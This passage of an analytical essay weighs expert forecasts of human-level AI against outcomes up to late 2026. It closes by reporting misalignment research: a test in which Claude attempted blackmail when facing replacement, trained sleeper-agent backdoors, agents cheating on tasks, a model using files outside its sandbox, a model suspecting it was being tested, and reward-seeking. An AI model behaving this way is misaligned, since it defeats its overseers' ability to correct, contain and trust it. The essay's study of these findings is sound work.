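| Brockman, June 2018 | AGI may not come soon, but "we can't rule it out"; computing power will keep growing for at least five years | Sensible on AGI, right on computing power |
| Clark, September 2022 | One model will do "a broad range of tasks", and industry will probably keep defining the frontier | Right on both |

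### The surveys behind Cotton-Barratt's figures

Cotton-Barratt told MPs that the surveys of AI researchers agreed surprisingly well. The best known, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), asked four groups for the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", defined as a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. It also asked how good or bad the long-run effects would be.

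| Group, 2012–2013 | Replies | Even odds by (median) | Chance of existential catastrophe (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 18% |
| Two conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 2050 | 6% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 18% |

The sample was lopsided, as only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading experts, while 72 had attended a conference on AGI (*Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, 2017). Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the AGI conferences, and people who attend them probably think AGI is worth working on. But the most-cited authors gave 2050, which is within the range Cotton-Barratt quoted, so this imbalance moved the overall date by about ten years at most.

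People who thought the question was silly may not have replied. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI, refused to answer and called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom chose 28 people who had not replied and pressed them to answer. Only three did, too few to show whether the others would have given later dates.

People also disagreed widely, which the median doesn't show. The mean year for even odds was 2081, because some people gave very distant dates. Both figures exclude the seven people who answered "never" to that question, and 28 answered "never" to the 90% question.

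The agreement that impressed Cotton-Barratt is weaker evidence than it sounds. Two earlier surveys covered 21 people at an AGI conference and 35 at a conference in Oxford, and some people attended both conferences. Müller and Bostrom also warned that AI forecasts tend to cluster around 25 years ahead, regardless of when they are made, and their own overall median was about 27 years ahead. They said they wanted to "gauge the perception" of experts, not produce well-founded predictions.

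Larger surveys gave later dates at first. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) describes one from 2016 with 352 responses. According to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), that survey put even odds by 2058, and researchers first surveyed in 2019 put them by 2060. The 2019 survey also included some of the 2016 respondents, whose combined date had moved from 2062 to 2076. Yet respondents in 2019 expected many specific milestones sooner than researchers had in 2016. Some of the gap with Müller and Bostrom comes from stricter definitions, since the 2019 survey asked about almost all economically relevant tasks, while theirs asked about most professions.

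After ChatGPT's release, researchers again expected human-level AI sooner. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 and found an aggregate forecast of a 50% chance by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey the year before. That returned the experts' forecast to the range that Cotton-Barratt gave MPs in 2016.

### AI's abilities in late 2026

Bostrom had left open how far AI's reasoning and grasp of language would improve by 2027. Three kinds of result show how much has changed since he spoke:

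- Length of tasks: METR (November 2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, estimates how long a task can be, in skilled human working time, before a model fails half the time. The figure was about an hour in March 2025. On newer and harder tasks, mostly in software, public models now reach up to 27 hours.
- Reasoning: the ARC Prize Foundation released *ARC-AGI-3* in March 2026, a test whose environments people could all solve, while leading models scored under 1%. In November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard version, and 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, quotes both results in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.
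- Mathematics: in September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*.

These results don't establish that machines can do most human professions, which is what Müller and Bostrom asked about. Software and mathematics suit AI because a computer can often check the answer, whereas many professions involve physical work or looking after people. Bostrom warned the Lords that people who see a robot do one task assume it can do everything a human with that skill could do, but that an AI's "bundles of competence" might be very different from ours.

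Even so, the White House's forecast looks less plausible now than it did in 2016. The officials reasoned that decades of trying to reach general AI by extending narrow systems had made little headway. They also recalled that the AI pioneer Herbert Simon had predicted in 1957 that computers would beat people at chess within ten years, but it took 40. This history was a good reason to distrust confident dates, but it was not evidence that general AI would arrive late. A footnote by the National Science and Technology Council gave the range of expert opinion as 2030 to centuries away. Since 2030 was only 14 years off, the range contradicted the consensus on "at least decades" that the officials reported on the same page.

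Narrow systems eventually led to much more general ones. Stephen Muggleton, a computer scientist on Jennings's panel in 2016, told MPs that neural networks had no built-in ability to communicate or collaborate, but within seven years millions of people were talking to them. Even the developers did not foresee everything these networks could do. Clark told senators in 2022 that outside users had discovered that GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, could write simple computer programs.

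Wooldridge is harder to judge on general AI, because his definition required a machine to be conscious and nobody knows how to settle whether one is. His clearest mistake was about a narrow technology, driverless cars. He told the Lords that he was "more bullish than Nick" about them and that engineers had already solved the technology, leaving mainly social and legal issues. Bostrom, who had a reputation as an alarmist, had said only that ten years might be enough to start seeing an effect.

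Cotton-Barratt's 10% cannot be right or wrong by itself, because a 10% forecast allows for either outcome. It is possible to compare it with a rival forecast:

support for A over B = probability A gave to what happened ÷ probability B gave to it

Jennings gave no number, but suppose he would have put the chance of human-level AI in the 2020s at 1%. Its arrival by the end of 2029 would favour the 10% forecast by ten to one, but the two forecasts give similar chances of it not arriving, 90% and 99%. A decade without human-level AI would therefore be only weak evidence that Jennings had judged the odds better in 2016.

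Stringer asked Jennings about AI getting out of control, not just about how capable it would become. If being "troubled" by this includes worrying about it, Jennings was wrong by January 2023, when Stringer's committee heard Michael Cohen's warning. If it means living through a disaster like the one in *The Terminator*, it is not yet known whether Jennings was right.

Brockman's main claim was easier to defend, since saying that nobody can rule something out is compatible with almost any result. He told the House that people would be "in a fog" about AGI for as long as computing power kept growing so fast. In his written statement, he made the firmer prediction that large increases would continue for at least five years, and they did. By 2022, according to Clark, the biggest models needed hundreds or thousands of specialised chips running for months. Brockman also listed hard tasks that future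 systems might do, including devising scientific experiments, performing surgery and directing thousands of self-driving cars across a city. AI has since advanced faster on research than on the physical tasks.

Clark gave no date for AGI in 2022. He said that AI was moving from specialised tools to "Swiss Army knives". His own testimony was evidence of this, because an Anthropic model had written nearly all of its conclusion, as he disclosed in the last footnote.

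### Were the capable systems misaligned?

None of this shows that Bostrom and Russell were right about the danger, because a very capable machine might still do what people want. Müller and Bostrom's survey respondents judged timing and danger separately. Attendees of the philosophy conference expected human-level AI in 2048 and put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 18%, while the most-cited authors expected it in 2050 and put the chance at 8%.

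Before 2022, witnesses had only simple examples of misalignment, such as the simulated boat race that Brockman described to Neal Dunn, a Florida congressman, in 2018. According to thezvi's *Congress Asks Better Questions*, Dunn asked in June 2025 about a more worrying case, an Anthropic test in which Claude "attempted to blackmail the chief engineer". Dunn also raised research on "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until something triggers a hidden behaviour.

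The blackmail test resembled Bostrom's argument about self-preservation, since the model was facing replacement. But the situation was fictional, and Anthropic had deliberately left the model few other ways to avoid being replaced. Researchers had also deliberately trained the hidden behaviour into the sleeper agents. The results showed that such behaviour can survive safety training, but not that it arises naturally.

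Tests in 2026 found that AI agents misbehaved without being asked to, some far more often than others. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026) measured how often agents cheated on tasks in 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Astra is one of the most capable models available, so more capable models do not always cheat more.

Developers can also reduce some kinds of misbehaviour. Anthropic tested whether its models would use files or passwords from outside a sandbox, a closed test environment that it had deliberately weakened. Claude Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios and its successor, Mythos 5.2, in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026).

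The low figure is less reassuring if the model can detect that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (December 2026) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that in 96% of cases an early version of Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was in a test. This finding makes Bostrom's doubts about good behaviour in tests harder to dismiss, though it does not show that Mythos 5.2 was hiding anything.

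Another study gives some support to the weak point in Cohen's warning to MPs, his assumption that an AI would pursue its training signal for its own sake. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (July 2026) took versions of an OpenAI model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another. The later versions sided more with the grader. Siding with a grader in an experiment is still much less extreme than what Cohen warned of, an AI seizing control of the signal and killing everyone.

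The tests so far support the modest claim that capable systems sometimes pursue things their makers did not intend. They can't show whether people will be able to control a system much more capable than themselves. Brockman told Congress in 2018 that nobody knew how hard this would be, and that is still a fair description.

### Witnesses who changed their position

Brockman's policy views have changed the most. In 2018 he wanted governments to measure AI and saw no need for a new agency. In November 2026 he and Altman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability, and show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Their proposal still relies on measurement,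 specifically of how well a model predicts text, but it would also require a company to stop if it reached a limit without adequate safeguards.

Clark has become more direct about the technology and the danger. In 2022 he presented testing largely as a way to build confidence in AI and help the economy. In *Testimony of Jack Clark* (Clark, 2025), he told a House committee that the United States could win the race to build "powerful AI", meaning systems far beyond those of the day. He added that winning was "necessary but not sufficient", because "we have to get safety right".

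In October 2020, Wooldridge still stood by his 2017 predictions. He had good reason to at the time, except for his prediction that driverless cars would reach the motorways, which had two years left to come true.
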